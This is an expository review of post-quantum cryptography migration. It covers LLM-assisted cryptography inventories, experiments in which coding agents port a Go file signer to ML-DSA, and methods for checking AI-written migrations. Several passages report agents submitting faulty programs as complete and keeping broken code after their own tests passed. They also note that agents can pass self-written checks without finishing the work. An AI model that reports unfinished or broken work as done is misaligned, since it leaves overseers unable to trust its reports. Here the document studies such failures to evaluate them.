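The last field lets a program sort thousands of entries and pick out the ones that need replacing. But this entry does not include the length of the RSA key, the file that contains the call or the documents the program signs. *Cryptoscope* (2025) describes a tool that produces such inventories and explains that the format can also record related keys and the location of each call.

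Even a full entry leaves out much of what a programmer needs. Zhang notes that these inventories rarely record how data flows around a cryptographic operation or how changing the algorithm would affect the surrounding code. The insurer's CBOM could list the signing call correctly but omit the 72-byte database column that will break the migration.

A CBOM can also miss cryptography if the tool that makes it decides where to look using an incomplete software bill of materials, the list of components in a program. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) tested popular tools for making these lists on software in six programming languages. No tool covered every way a component can get into a program. *Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes some differences between these tools' results to ambiguities in the specifications they follow.

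### What a language model can add

A language model can find cryptography in code even when the names don't mention the algorithm. For example, it can follow the calls in a program named SIGNPAY and work out that it makes an RSA signature. It can also recognise a custom implementation of RSA from the arithmetic, because few other routines raise very large numbers to a power and keep the remainder after division. A text search for "RSA" would miss that routine if the programmer never used the term.

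A model can also help decide whether a use of cryptography needs fixing. Crypsy marked 91 components in the live services as possibly weak, but Näther and Hirsch estimated that only about 30% of these warnings called for action. Many were about an old hash function used only to give short names to files or cached data, where security isn't needed. A model can recognize such cases by reading what the program does with the result, which a rule that matches the function's name cannot do.

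Hirsch and a different group tested models on an earlier step, deciding which software to examine. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026), they gave five small models the name, description and direct dependencies of about 65,000 Fedora Linux packages. Each model voted on whether a package involved cryptography, and the majority decided. The researchers checked 390 packages by hand.

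| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Five local models, first prompts | 74% | 70% |
| Five local models, improved prompts | 78% | 95% |
| Three local models, tested on packages not used to choose them | 79% | 86% |
| Four commercial online models, first prompts | 84% | 87% |

The researchers improved the prompts using the same 390 packages, so the figures after that change are probably somewhat too high. The models still seem useful for deciding where to start a more careful search. They never read any code, so the results don't measure how well they would find cryptography in the insurer's own programs, which have no public description.

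### The Quantum-Safe Code Auditor

The study closest to the insurer's problem is by Shaw (2026), in *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing*. He is an independent researcher, and his tool works in four stages:

1. A scanner searches source files for text patterns in 15 classes. Most concern public-key algorithms such as RSA and ECDSA, but some cover older ciphers and hash functions or keys written into the code.
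2. Anthropic's Claude receives each match with the code around it and the file path. It labels the match as production code, test code or safe, and gives a severity and a confidence score.
3. A formula gives each finding a risk score from 0 to 10.
4. The tool writes a report with the file, line, recommended replacement and estimated effort, and can post the findings to GitHub as tasks.

Shaw ran it on five open-source libraries: python-rsa, python-ecdsa, python-jose, node-jsonwebtoken and the Java version of Bouncy Castle. It produced 5,775 findings, and he labelled a sample of 602 himself.

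| Shaw's label | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerable use in production code | 298 | 49.5% |
| Test code | 188 | 31.2% |
| Safe in its context, such as documentation | 110 | 18.3% |
| Safe version of the algorithm | 6 | 1.0% |

He reports 72% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 84%. He excludes the 188 findings in test code from the precision figure because a user could have told the tool to skip the test folder. Including them lowers precision to 49.5%, so about half of the findings were false alarms.

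All 188 findings came from python-ecdsa, and their file paths showed that they were in test code. Claude was supposed to label test code, but it passed these findings with a confidence of at least 0.7. Shaw calls this a configuration gap, but Claude's job was to judge the findings, and it also misjudged these. He did not run the tool without the model, so it is unknown how many false alarms Claude removed.

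Shaw's recall figure follows from how he defined a miss. He counted only uses that matched one of the 15 patterns, and the scanner reports every match, so by that definition it could not miss anything. A wrapper with an unusual name, or home-made RSA, would not appear in the total. Claude could not have found them either, because it saw only the code that the patterns had already picked out. Shaw also does not report how often Claude wrongly marked a real use as safe.

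The risk score comes from a method for finding the lowest energy of a quantum system, which Shaw simulates on an ordinary computer. The energy is

H = −w_S Z₀ − w_G Z₁ + λ Z₀Z₁

Here w_S is proportional to the logarithm of the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, that an attacker would need to break the algorithm. w_G is proportional to the security lost to Grover's algorithm, a quantum method that speeds up guessing keys. λ adjusts the score when both apply. Z₀ and Z₁ can each be measured only as +1 or −1, so the lowest energy is the smallest of four sums, which a person can work out by hand. The quantum simulation therefore gives no information that an ordinary weighted formula wouldn't.

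The scores are also hard to defend as priorities. The library node-jsonwebtoken scored 7.00, which means immediate migration, while python-ecdsa scored 3.54, which means migration within 12 months. By the estimates Shaw cites, breaking the usual elliptic curve would take about 2,330 error-corrected qubits and breaking RSA-2048 about 4,096, so ECDSA would probably fall first. But Shaw's w_S is larger for RSA-2048 because breaking it takes more qubits. The formula also leaves out how long the data must stay secret, which the European company's register includes.

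The five libraries are built for cryptography, so cryptographic terms appear openly and often in their code. The insurer's claims system would contain far fewer uses of cryptography, and they might be harder to spot. None of the library code was in COBOL. Because of Claude's rate limits, some files in Bouncy Castle, the largest library, went through only the text search. Shaw's work shows that this kind of pipeline is easy to build, but it provides little evidence about whether the pipeline would find all the cryptography in an old system.

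### Agents compared with ordinary scanners

The model in Shaw's tool only labels extracts, whereas a coding agent could open other files to follow a call, run the program and watch which connections it makes. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared an agent with Bandit, a rule-based checker for Python code. The agent's recall never rose above 25%, and it took hours, while Bandit took less than a minute.

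That study used small, free models such as Qwen2.5 and looked for security flaws in general, so it is weak evidence about the leading agents of December 2026. Companies using AI have since found real bugs in well-reviewed cryptographic libraries, which takes closer reading than noticing an RSA call. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) cites another comparison of GPT-4o mini with four Java checkers, but that model is also long out of date. A useful test would run a current agent and a good scanner on the same legacy system, whose cryptography is already known, and count what each one found.

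It is probably best to use both a scanner and an agent. The scanner gives the same answer every time and covers tens of thousands of files in minutes. The agent is slower and may give different answers on different runs, so it makes sense to use it for wrappers, unclear cases and code that the scanner cannot parse.

### False alarms and missed uses

If half of Shaw's 5,775 findings are false and each takes five minutes to dismiss, a reviewer would spend about 240 hours, or six weeks, dismissing them. False alarms can also lead developers to miss real problems. The Go study cites research in which developers often rejected warnings from cryptography checkers because so many were wrong.

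A missed use of RSA causes no failure at first. The insurer reports that it has finished migrating, while RSA still protects, say, a nightly transfer of medical claims that an attacker is recording. Sometimes the mistake shows up later, when the hospital switches off RSA and the transfer fails. But if the missed item is an old archive whose keys RSA protects, there may never be a failure to reveal the mistake.

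Hirsch and colleagues therefore chose their three models with a score that gave 70% of the weight to recall and 30% to correctly ruling out irrelevant packages. Many false alarms are acceptable in an inventory tool if a model later filters out most of them, but that model can also discard real findings. The insurer could limit the damage by keeping the rejected findings and having a person check a sample.

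### How to tell whether an inventory is complete

Before running Crypsy on the ten services, Näther and Hirsch listed the cryptography they could find by hand. Crypsy found everything on the list, but they warn that this does not prove full coverage because the list was incomplete. People and tools may both miss the same forgotten program. CISA planned a similar comparison for federal systems in 2024, and it would have the same weakness.

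A benchmark avoids this problem because its makers know every use of cryptography in it. NIST (2024) drew up a similar functional test plan for discovery tools. Such tests can show that a tool finds RSA in a Java program or a web server's settings, but not that the insurer ran it on every server.

Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it looks, because their answers can be correlated. Hirsch and colleagues estimated that their five models gave about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. With n models and a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so at a correlation of one half, any number of models would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones. The estimate probably overstates the problem, since five models that were always right would also agree every time. But models can still make the same mistakes, so an organisation should not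 treat a unanimous "no" as proof.

Checking a sample of the items a search ruled out is a more direct way to estimate what it missed, but the sample has to be large. In the Fedora study, 8.2% of all votes were "yes", so at least 37,000 packages received no "yes" votes. The researchers checked 65 of those by hand. Even if none of the 65 had involved cryptography, the rate among the others could still have been as high as about 4.5% at the 95% confidence level, or around 1,700 missed packages.

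An organisation can prove what it searched more easily than it can prove that it found all its cryptography. Zelenovic and colleagues recommend keeping a map of what the search covered, a confidence level for each system and a register of exceptions. An agent could update these records as programs change. For the insurer, an entry that reads "source code lost, supplier has not answered" is more useful than a clean report that omits the system.

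### Keeping the inventory secret

A finished inventory lists an organisation's weak points. Outsiders can already see which algorithms a public website uses, so those entries reveal little. But the internal entries could show an attacker which connections carry data that must stay secret for 15 years and which systems nobody can upgrade before 2033, and therefore which traffic is worth recording now. Zelenovic and colleagues published only anonymised extracts from their company's register.

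Copies of these inventories also spread. Crypsy's output gives the exact file and algorithm settings for each finding, and Shaw's tool can post its findings on GitHub, where anyone could read them if the project is public. Federal agencies send their inventories to CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director every year, which puts the weak points of many agencies in one place. Zelenovic and colleagues want buyers to require a CBOM from suppliers, which would help the insurer find hidden cryptography but would also give many customers a copy of each supplier's list.

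Using an agent adds another copy if the model runs on someone else's servers. Hirsch and colleagues ran their five models on their own machines for this reason, using seven data-centre GPUs for up to three days. With better prompts, the local models did about as well on the same 390 packages as the online models of 2025 did without them. An insurer could use a local model for its most sensitive systems, but it would have to do without the strongest models.

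## Can agents replace it correctly?

An inventory might show that one of the insurer's programs signs payment instructions with an elliptic-curve algorithm. An agent replacing that algorithm with ML-DSA can fail in several ways. The new program may not compile. It may run and accept its own signatures, which is all a local round trip tests, while the bank rejects every one. Even if the bank accepts the signatures, the program may leak its key through its running time, as the reference code for Kyber did on some processors.

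Researchers have run only a few experiments on this step, and the success rates are not comparable because the experiments used different models, programs and definitions of success. The test dates also matter a lot. No model in a 2025 test finished a post-quantum migration, but by September 2026 two leading agents had finished a small one in all four scored trials.

### Android apps in 2025

Strauss and colleagues surveyed Android apps and found no post-quantum cryptography in production. They also tested whether language models could upgrade the apps' code, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini Flash 2.0 and DeepSeek as simple code editors and, where the model supported it, as agents.

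All the models could replace the old hash function SHA-1 with SHA-256. This can take a one-word change, because Android programs usually specify a hash function by name. It is not a post-quantum migration, because SHA-1 is already weak against ordinary computers. No model completed a move to Kyber or Dilithium (now ML-KEM and ML-DSA), which requires new functions, edits to several files, an extra library and steps to stay compatible with existing code. The models kept leaving parts out or getting them wrong, and sometimes they inserted calls to placeholder functions without the code to make them work. Even as agents, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to produce patches that both compiled and were secure.

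The two-page poster omits the number of tasks and how many attempts each model made. The models are also several generations old, so the result is now mainly useful as a baseline.

### Short pieces of Python

A year later, Pallarés de Bonrostro, González-Tablas and González Vasco (2026) gave models a much smaller task in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Migration of Code Fragments*. They built 800 pairs of short Python fragments, where one fragment uses the old cryptography and the other does the same job with a post-quantum replacement. The pairs cover six families of cryptography and cases that combine several. Each category has its own tests, which run the code to check whether it still works.

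The researchers gave the task to GPT-4.1 with no special preparation (zero-shot). They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4.1-mini and CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini did best, well ahead of zero-shot GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini's code worked in 92.5% of cases, and its average similarity to the reference solutions was 0.9072, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity score matters less, because a fragment can match the reference in all but one word and still check a signature against the wrong key.

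A success rate of 92.5% per fragment would not be enough for a whole program. If a program had ten places to change, and each independently had a 92.5% chance of coming out right, all ten would be right only 46% of the time. With 50 places, the figure would be 2%. Real mistakes are not independent, and an agent that tests its work can fix some of them, but the calculation helps explain why results on fragments do not carry over easily to whole programs.

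The researchers also tried the approach on six open-source projects. It produced useful changes where the cryptography was in its own module, but had problems in larger projects with complicated dependencies between modules. Strauss and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty. In the insurer's system, the signing call may well be in one module, but the 72-byte database column is outside it.

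General-purpose agents have migrated a complete program without fine-tuning. A few months earlier, Pallarés de Bonrostro and colleagues had concluded that fine-tuning is essential for reliable migration, which may have been true of the models they tested.

In the same month, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Phased Hybrid PQC-TLS Migration via DevSecOps Pipeline*, measured how many bad migrations pass a check that reads code without running it. They made 80 attempts to have a language model migrate code, and received 55 responses. Although they first parsed the code to check its structure, 24 of the 55 (43.6%) failed when they ran it, because the model had invented details of how to call a function, such as which arguments it takes. Parsing misses this mistake because a call with an invented argument is still grammatically correct code. An agent that runs its own code would see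 the error at once, which is a large advantage over a model that only writes an answer.

### The file signer

The most detailed experiment, in its revised version of September 2026, used a small program that signs files with RSA-2048. The program is written in Go, a language common in servers and command-line tools, and has three commands, which create a key pair, sign a file and verify a signature. Researchers asked coding agents to leave this program unchanged and write a second one that had the same commands but used ML-DSA-44.

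The agents also received a contract, a written specification of how the new program must behave. The contract took priority wherever it conflicted with the old code. An agent could not just copy the old program's behavior, because RSA and ML-DSA work differently. The old program's version of RSA produces the same signature each time it signs the same file, but the contract required fresh randomness in every ML-DSA signature, which makes some physical attacks on the key harder.

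ML-DSA also takes a context string, a label of up to 255 bytes. The *post quantum* documentation page for viem, an Ethereum programming library, recommends using it to separate signatures made for different protocols, and notes that verification fails if the signer and verifier supply different contexts. The contract set the label to "filesigner/v1". It also required standard file formats for the keys and separate error codes for wrong and malformed signatures.

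The agents worked without internet access. They had the Go compiler, documentation, OpenSSL, and Cloudflare's CIRCL library, which already contains ML-DSA. They could test against OpenSSL during development, but the finished program had to run without it. Their instructions were to test the program and fix every failure before submitting it. Each attempt was limited to one hour and 60 steps.

After each attempt, the researchers built whatever program the agent had left behind and ran 40 checks on it, using a new random message.

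| Checks | What they cover |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Both programs exist and OpenSSL supports ML-DSA-44 |
| 5–8 | The new program makes keys, signs, and accepts its own signature, which is 2,420 bytes long |
| 9–19 | OpenSSL can load the program's keys, and each accepts the other's signatures |
| 20–27 | The program rejects a changed message, a wrong key, a wrong or empty context and a damaged signature |
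| 28–32 | The program reports bad input, such as a signature of the wrong length or an RSA key, as malformed |
| 33–35 | Keys still work after the program reloads them |
| 36–37 | The public key matches the private one, and the program accepts a key file with Windows line endings |
| 38–40 | Signing the same message again gives a different signature that is also valid |

Checks 5 to 8 contain the local round trip. In checks 9 to 19, OpenSSL plays the same role as the bank does for the insurer, because it is an implementation developed independently of the agent's code.

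The researchers took care that each test measured what it was supposed to. To damage a signature, for example, the checker flips one bit in the first 2,336 bytes, because the last 84 bytes follow a strict format and a change there could make the signature malformed instead of merely wrong. The researchers also ran the checker on 16 prepared cases, and it gave the expected result on all of them. Three cases were correct, and the others had a planted fault, such as a program that accepted every signature, or a missing tool.

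### Results for the local models

Most of the attempts used open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, inside a simple program that passed each model's commands to the computer and returned the output. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and newer Qwen3.8, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. All three are small, with about 30 billion parameters each. The researchers ran Qwen3.8 with two sizes of context window, which is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model can take into account at once. Each of the four set-ups had 40 attempts, for a total of 160.

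| Model | Context window (tokens) | Passed all 40 checks | How most failed attempts ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 32K | 0 of 40 | The agent submitted a faulty program |
| Qwen3.8 | 128K | 36 of 40 | Replies hit the length limit before giving a usable command |
| Qwen3.8 | 32K | 4 of 40 | The window filled up, or replies contained no usable command |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 128K | 0 of 40 | The agent ran out of steps |

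Of the 52 programs that passed the local round trip by verifying their own signatures, 40 passed everything else and 12, almost a quarter, failed the outside requirements. All 12 came from the weaker set-ups. At least seven came from Qwen3-Coder, three from Nemotron, and none from Qwen3.8 with the larger window. Every Qwen3-Coder and Nemotron program that passed the local round trip failed an outside requirement.

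The models also differed in how far a user could trust a program they submitted as complete. Qwen3-Coder submitted a program in 32 of its 40 attempts, and all 32 were wrong. Qwen3.8 with the larger window submitted 27 programs, and all 27 were correct. In its other nine successes, the attempt ended before the agent submitted anything, and the researchers found the working program only because they tested whatever was there.

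Qwen3.8 succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts on the researchers' own hardware, which matters to organisations that do not want to send code to an outside company, such as an insurer worried about who sees its weak points. A typical attempt took about 26 minutes. With only 40 attempts, the long-run success rate on this task could plausibly be between about 77% and 96%.

### The key file that only one program could read

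Qwen3-Coder made the same mistake with the key file format in two attempts. The CIRCL library can return an ML-DSA-44 public key as 1,312 bare bytes. The contract required PEM, a standard file format with a text label for the type of contents, followed by the contents as encoded text. Other programs expect a file labelled "PUBLIC KEY" to contain a structure that gives the algorithm and the lengths of the parts before the key itself. For ML-DSA-44, this adds 22 bytes. Private keys need a similar structure.

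In both attempts, the agent wrote CIRCL's key bytes straight into the file under the standard label. The program's key-loading code removed the label and passed the bytes back to CIRCL, which accepted them, so signing and verification worked. OpenSSL rejected the key in the same file because the bytes did not have the structure that the label specifies.

The program could not detect this because the same agent had written the code that saved keys and the code that loaded them, and both contained the same wrong assumption. If store is the function that writes a key k to a file, and load is the function that reads it back, a local round trip tests only whether

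load(store(k)) = k

The test would have passed with any format that the two functions shared, even if the agent had saved every key backwards and reversed it on loading. OpenSSL has its own load function, which its developers wrote from the published format, so the agent's assumption could not affect it.

Each of these two programs passed 22 checks and failed 18, but nobody else could have used their keys. There were fewer than 18 separate mistakes, because several checks needed signatures that OpenSSL could not make once it had failed to load a key. The programs also reported signatures of the wrong length as wrong instead of malformed, and they signed without fresh randomness.

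This kind of mistake is less serious than the silent weaknesses that critics of AI-written cryptography fear most, because the bank would reject the insurer's new key on the first day of testing. The key is sound, and a short program could convert it to the right format. The insurer would lose only time, unless it had trusted its own tests and already switched off the old signatures.

Some mistakes shared by signing and verification would take longer to notice. If an agent forgot the context string in both, the program would still accept its own signatures. A partner that also left the context empty would accept them too, so nobody would have a reason to recheck the code. The insurer would lose the separation between protocols that the context was meant to provide.

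### Feedback from the checker

In half of the attempts, the agent could also use the command "check" to run the same kind of test on its unfinished program and see each check's name and result, with a short explanation. The researchers thought this might help agents fix mistakes that the agents' own tests missed, but agents with the checker did no better in any of the four set-ups.

Qwen3.8 with the larger window succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts without the checker and 18 of 20 with it. All 18 successful attempts that had the checker used it, but their programs passed all 40 checks on the first run. With the smaller window, Qwen3.8 never got as far as using the checker. Nemotron used it in only two attempts, both unsuccessful.

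Qwen3-Coder did need the help, and it ran the checker in 16 of 20 attempts. Three of these show what it did with the results:

- One agent saw that OpenSSL could not load its keys. It read the library's documentation and then tested key generation, signing and verification using only its own program. Those tests passed, so it left the code as it was.
- Another had signed with an empty context and verified with "filesigner/v1", so even its local round trip failed. The checker reported this, and the agent switched to a signing function that takes a context. The round trip then passed, but its key files were still unreadable to OpenSSL.
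- A third had mixed up the order of the public and private keys that a library function returned. It rewrote the program twice and kept the mistake both times.

The model received the right information but lacked the knowledge or persistence to act on it, so these results do not show that independent tests are useless. Agents in both groups could run OpenSSL whenever they liked, which means the comparison measures only the benefit of a more convenient version of a tool they already had. Using the checker was also optional. An organisation could instead require a program to pass before accepting it, but nobody has tested how much that would help.

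The one clear case of an agent using the results to finish the job involved a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Its first run of the checker found 19 failures. It revised the program, which passed all 40 checks on the second run.

### The size of the context window

Qwen3.8 succeeded in 36 attempts with a 128K-token context window and in four with a 32K-token window. The researchers changed nothing else and started both attempts in each pair from the same random seed, so the results can be compared pair by pair. The model succeeded only with the large window in 33 pairs and only with the small window in one.

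The reason is that the window has to hold the agent's history, which includes each command, its output and, in this set-up, the model's earlier reasoning. Each reply could take up to about 8K tokens, so a 32K window with space for a full reply leaves roughly 24K for history. As the history grew past that point, the software allowed shorter and shorter replies and eventually refused the request. Of the 40 attempts with the small window, 21 ended because the history no longer fitted, and the other 19 ended after three unusable replies in a row. In nine of those 19, the model had used its whole allowance on reasoning and never reached a command.

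Only six of the small-window attempts left a program that compiled, compared with 38 of the large-window attempts. The difference came from the window size, so someone who had tested Qwen3.8 only at 32K would have concluded that it could not do the task.

A bigger context window is not enough for every model, though. Nemotron had a 128K-token window, but its longest history was about 78K tokens, and 28 of its 40 attempts used up all their steps. It often tried to use software packages that were not available offline, and the program failed to build.

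The file signer is tiny compared with a legacy system. An agent working on the insurer's claims system would have to read old programs, record layouts and database definitions before changing anything, and these would all take up space in its context window. Splitting the work into small pieces helps, but then no single agent sees both the signing call and the database column it affects.

### Four trials with leading agents

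The researchers also ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Each model did the task once with the checker and once without it. All four programs passed all 40 checks. A fifth attempt, by Claude, lost its connection after six actions, and the researchers reran it.

These trials show that an agent can complete the task with the information the researchers supplied, so the contract was not impossible or badly worded. They also suggest that the 2025 result is out of date. But four successes are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all four trials had used the same agent under the same conditions, an agent with a true success rate of only 47% would pass all four about one time in twenty. Each model had only two trials, and an agent with a 22% success rate would pass both about as often. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least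 99% of the time, researchers would need about 300 successes without a failure.

The trials also cannot show why the leading agents did better, because the agents differed in their models, the tools around those models, and how the tools handled long histories.

### When agents also write the tests

The file signer had an independent check. In much real work, the same agents write both the program and its tests, so a wrong assumption can spread from one to the other. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, measured how much such tests miss. Their agents adapted an existing hardware design for ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 to a new card that stores keys and uses them on request, much like the insurer's signing device. The agents wrote the circuits, the supporting software, the tests and the reviews.

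The work succeeded by the usual standards. All six operations on the finished card matched the reference output byte for byte. The card's interface could accept 85 of the 285 official NIST test cases, and the card passed all 85. It also passed 484 further known-answer tests for ML-DSA. The agents estimated that the human operator spent about 19 hours on the project over 15 weeks, excluding time spent waiting.

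To see what the tests would miss, the researchers used a tool that makes one small random change to a finished circuit, then checked whether any test failed. They did this 399 times across three parts of the design, and the tests caught 303 of the changes, or 76%. At least 19 of the 96 missed changes had no effect on what the circuit did. Excluding harmless changes, the tests caught between 80% and 93%.

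The agents had also planted their own faults to check their tests, and in the supporting software the tests caught all 402. This was guaranteed, because the agents had to improve each test until it caught every fault they had planted. The result shows that the tests can fail when the code is wrong, but not how well they catch faults the agents did not think of. The 402 and the 399 come from different parts of the system, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

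The gaps in the tests were in behavior that ordinary use never triggers. When an ML-KEM device receives a damaged ciphertext, it must return a random-looking secret instead of an error, so that an attacker learns nothing from its response. None of the measured tests for this operation included a damaged ciphertext. An agent later wrote tests with expected answers taken from the standard, which raised the share of faults caught in that part from 48% to 74%. The original circuit passed the new tests, so it had been correct all along, but the earlier tests had not checked for this.

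In another case, the circuit that verifies signatures lacked some of the checks that reject malformed ones. It still passed every known-answer test, because none of the test signatures was malformed in the relevant way. The mistake was already in the older design, and an agent found it while reviewing which checks the official test cases reach. For the insurer, this kind of error is worse than an unreadable key file, because every genuine signature still works and normal use would not reveal the problem.

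### What the experiments leave untested

The file-signer results cover one short program and one version of ML-DSA, and the agents called a library that already contained the algorithm. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an agent writing its own implementation of ML-DSA, but researchers then formally verified the code.

Passing the 40 checks does not show that a program resists timing attacks or other side channels. The checks also lack known-answer tests, which can catch errors that an exchange of messages misses. *PQC-Corpus* (Saha Dip, Fakorede and Farooq, 2026) gives an example of code where such tests could matter. In 2024, the developers of a Rust library for ML-KEM updated it from the draft standard to the final one. One change added a byte identifying the size of ML-KEM in use to the step that turns a random seed into a pair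 of keys. Without that byte, the library's public keys would still work with other programs. But another program that loaded the same seed would produce different keys, so it could not decrypt messages encrypted to the original public key. An agent that had learned from older code could easily leave the byte out.

Current agents still need a proper test on the larger projects that earlier models failed on. Saha Dip and colleagues mention PQCMigrate-Bench, a set of ten tasks taken from the history of open-source projects, with tests that the agents cannot see. Their own collection, which links reported problems in 179 public repositories to the code changes and reviews that resolved them, could supply many more tasks. Because the real solutions are public, they advise anyone building a test from the collection to hide links to the solution, remove later comments, and separate the examples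 by project and date.

Some problems appear only when real users connect. When Meta introduced post-quantum key exchange, the larger keys added an extra round trip to some resumed connections, and an open-source library turned out to have a race condition. A test that exchanges a few files between two programs on the same computer would be unlikely to find either problem.

None of these experiments involved COBOL, or a database of old signatures that the new program still had to accept. The file signer had no partner that needed to change at the same time, and nothing else depended on the length of its signatures. Most importantly, the researchers had already written the contract, which specified which context string to use, how to store the keys and how to report each kind of error. The insurer has no such document for its connection to the bank. Somebody would have to write one by reading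 old code and asking the bank. If they got the key format wrong, even an agent that followed the contract perfectly would produce keys that the bank could not load.

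## How AI-written migrations can be checked

An agent that rewrites the insurer's payment program will probably report that the work is finished and the tests pass, but the insurer needs independent evidence. Methods for checking the program range from comparing outputs, which takes minutes, to mathematical proof, which has taken teams of experts years. These methods catch different mistakes, and an agent can pass some of the checks without completing the migration.

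### Known-answer tests and random signatures

Known-answer tests are the easiest check to start with. NIST publishes test cases for its algorithms, and a program can be tested against them after every change. Nearly any error in the arithmetic changes the output, so a full match is good evidence that the program calculates correctly on those inputs.

A passing test is weak evidence that the code handles other inputs correctly. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents writing a large collection of security software, including FrodoKEM, a lattice method for key establishment that comes in several sizes. An agent packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. That version passed its tests, and only checking against known answers for the larger sizes revealed the mistake. If the insurer uses ML-KEM-768 with hospitals and ML-KEM-1024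 with the bank, it has to test both.

In an ordinary upgrade, a tester can compare the outputs of the old and new programs, but this is harder with signatures. An ML-DSA signature will never match an RSA one. By default, ML-DSA also mixes 32 fresh random bytes into each signature, so two correct programs will produce different signatures for the same message, as will one program run twice. A tester can fix the random bytes or use the version in the standard that replaces them with zeros. Either makes the output predictable, but the test no longer covers the program's source of random numbers.

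The file-signer experiment, which Alquwayfili (2026) describes in *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, compared verdicts instead of bytes. Let A be the new program and B an independent one. For a message m and the required context c, both of these must hold:

verify_B(A's public key, m, sign_A(m, c), c) = accept

verify_A(B's public key, m, sign_B(m, c), c) = accept

A program that accepted everything would satisfy the second line, which is why the experiment also included inputs that the program had to reject.

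### Tests built from past bugs

Project Wycheproof is a public collection of test inputs based on known attacks and earlier mistakes. One example is a public key that forces the shared secret to zero. Many of the inputs are invalid, so a program passes by rejecting them. This fills a gap left by known-answer tests, which mostly use well-formed data. The files are free, and a programmer only has to write a small adapter for each library.

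Passing Wycheproof's tests shows that the library does not repeat the mistakes in the collection. The tests cannot cover mistakes that nobody has recorded yet, and people have had less time to find mistakes in post-quantum code than in RSA code. The tests also check only the code that runs on the test machine. Cryspen, which develops the libcrux library, runs Wycheproof's tests automatically, but in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) admits to a bug of his own in fallback code that the modern Arm computers he tested on never used. An insurer with old servers should run the tests on them.

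### Interoperability and differential testing

An interoperability test catches mistakes that an agent has made consistently on both sides of its own program. One of Philipp's agents wrote the part of SSH, the remote-login protocol, that turns a shared secret into encryption keys, but it hashed the inputs in the wrong order. The opening exchange with the independent program OpenSSH still succeeded, because the steps that check the server's identity do not use those keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. A tester who stopped once the two programs connected would have missed the mistake, so the insurer should send complete test payments to the bank.

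The main difficulty in interoperability testing is finding a partner. For example, an insurer can test against OpenSSL for free, but only its bank can test the insurer's private payment format, and the bank has to provide a test system. Interoperability tests also tend to use valid messages, so they do not show whether either side would accept a forged one.

Differential testing sends the same input, often a malformed one, to many implementations and looks for differences in their results. *Chai* (Villa, Kim et al., 2026) adds agents to this technique. An agent proposes a change to a valid message, and an ordinary program builds the altered message so that anyone can reproduce it. Every library then checks the same bytes. If their results differ, the software removes changes one at a time until only those that cause the difference remain. A model sorts the results, and a person reviews every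 report before it leaves the system.

Researchers used Chai to test 47 libraries that handle website certificates or login tokens, written in eight programming languages. They found more than 100 vulnerabilities and security bugs, including a critical one in the widely used wolfSSL library, which its maintainers have patched. For certificates, 1,500 test inputs produced 147 distinct disagreements and cost $52.50. The best earlier tool had found 73 after about 500,000 inputs.

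Review took far longer than discovery, with each disclosure taking two to five hours to prepare. The researchers consider this final check ethically mandatory because false reports waste open-source maintainers' time.

Libraries sometimes behave differently because a standard leaves a choice open. One library may reject a login token it has seen before, while another requires the application to check for reuse. Both follow the standard, but an application that relies on the first library's check is unsafe with the second. An agent could create this problem by swapping one library for another during a migration, and every test with valid messages would still pass.

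Chai finds a flaw only if at least two implementations of the same standard disagree. It would miss a mistake that they all share, and it has nothing to compare when only the insurer and its bank use a format.

### Timing tests

None of these tests would detect that a program's running time depends on its key, as in the KyberSlash flaw. Dudect looks for such leaks by timing a program repeatedly on two groups of inputs and using a statistical test to see whether the times differ. TIMECOP marks secret data as undefined and runs the program under Valgrind, which warns when undefined data affects a branch or a memory address. Philipp turned both tools into pass-or-fail checks because proofs and known-answer tests give an agent no feedback about timing.

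A clean result applies only to the compiled program and code paths tested and, with dudect, to the processor used. Bhargavan warns that compilers can turn careful source code into code that branches on secrets. Microsoft therefore analyses compiled programs as well as source code, using a tool called Revizor. Neither dudect nor TIMECOP measures power use, which matters more for a payment card than for a server.

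Timing leaks are harder to check for in ML-DSA because a correct signer discards unsuitable attempts and starts again. On the card that Park and colleagues built, signing took about five attempts on average. The total signing time varies even when nothing leaks, so someone has to decide which variations are harmless. Philipp lists timing tests for ML-KEM but none for ML-DSA.

### What a formal proof covers

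Formal verification can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. An engineer writes a specification of what the code must do, and software checks a proof that the code meets it.

The open-source project mlkem-native is useful because its developers have published a detailed account of what they have and have not proved about their implementation of ML-KEM. The implementation is mostly in C, with the speed-critical parts in assembly. Amazon says members of its cloud team helped start the project as an alternative to writing their own version.

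| Part of the code | Tool | What the proofs establish | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | CBMC | The code stays within its memory and avoids overflows and other undefined behaviour | Whether it computes ML-KEM correctly, and whether its timing reveals secrets |
| Assembly for 64-bit Arm and x86 processors | HOL Light | Each routine computes the right result, stays within its memory and has no secret-dependent branches or memory addresses | Power use and leaks from speculative execution, where a processor runs instructions before it knows it needs them |
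| Assembly for other processors, such as RISC-V | None | Nothing | Everything, so the developers rely on tests |

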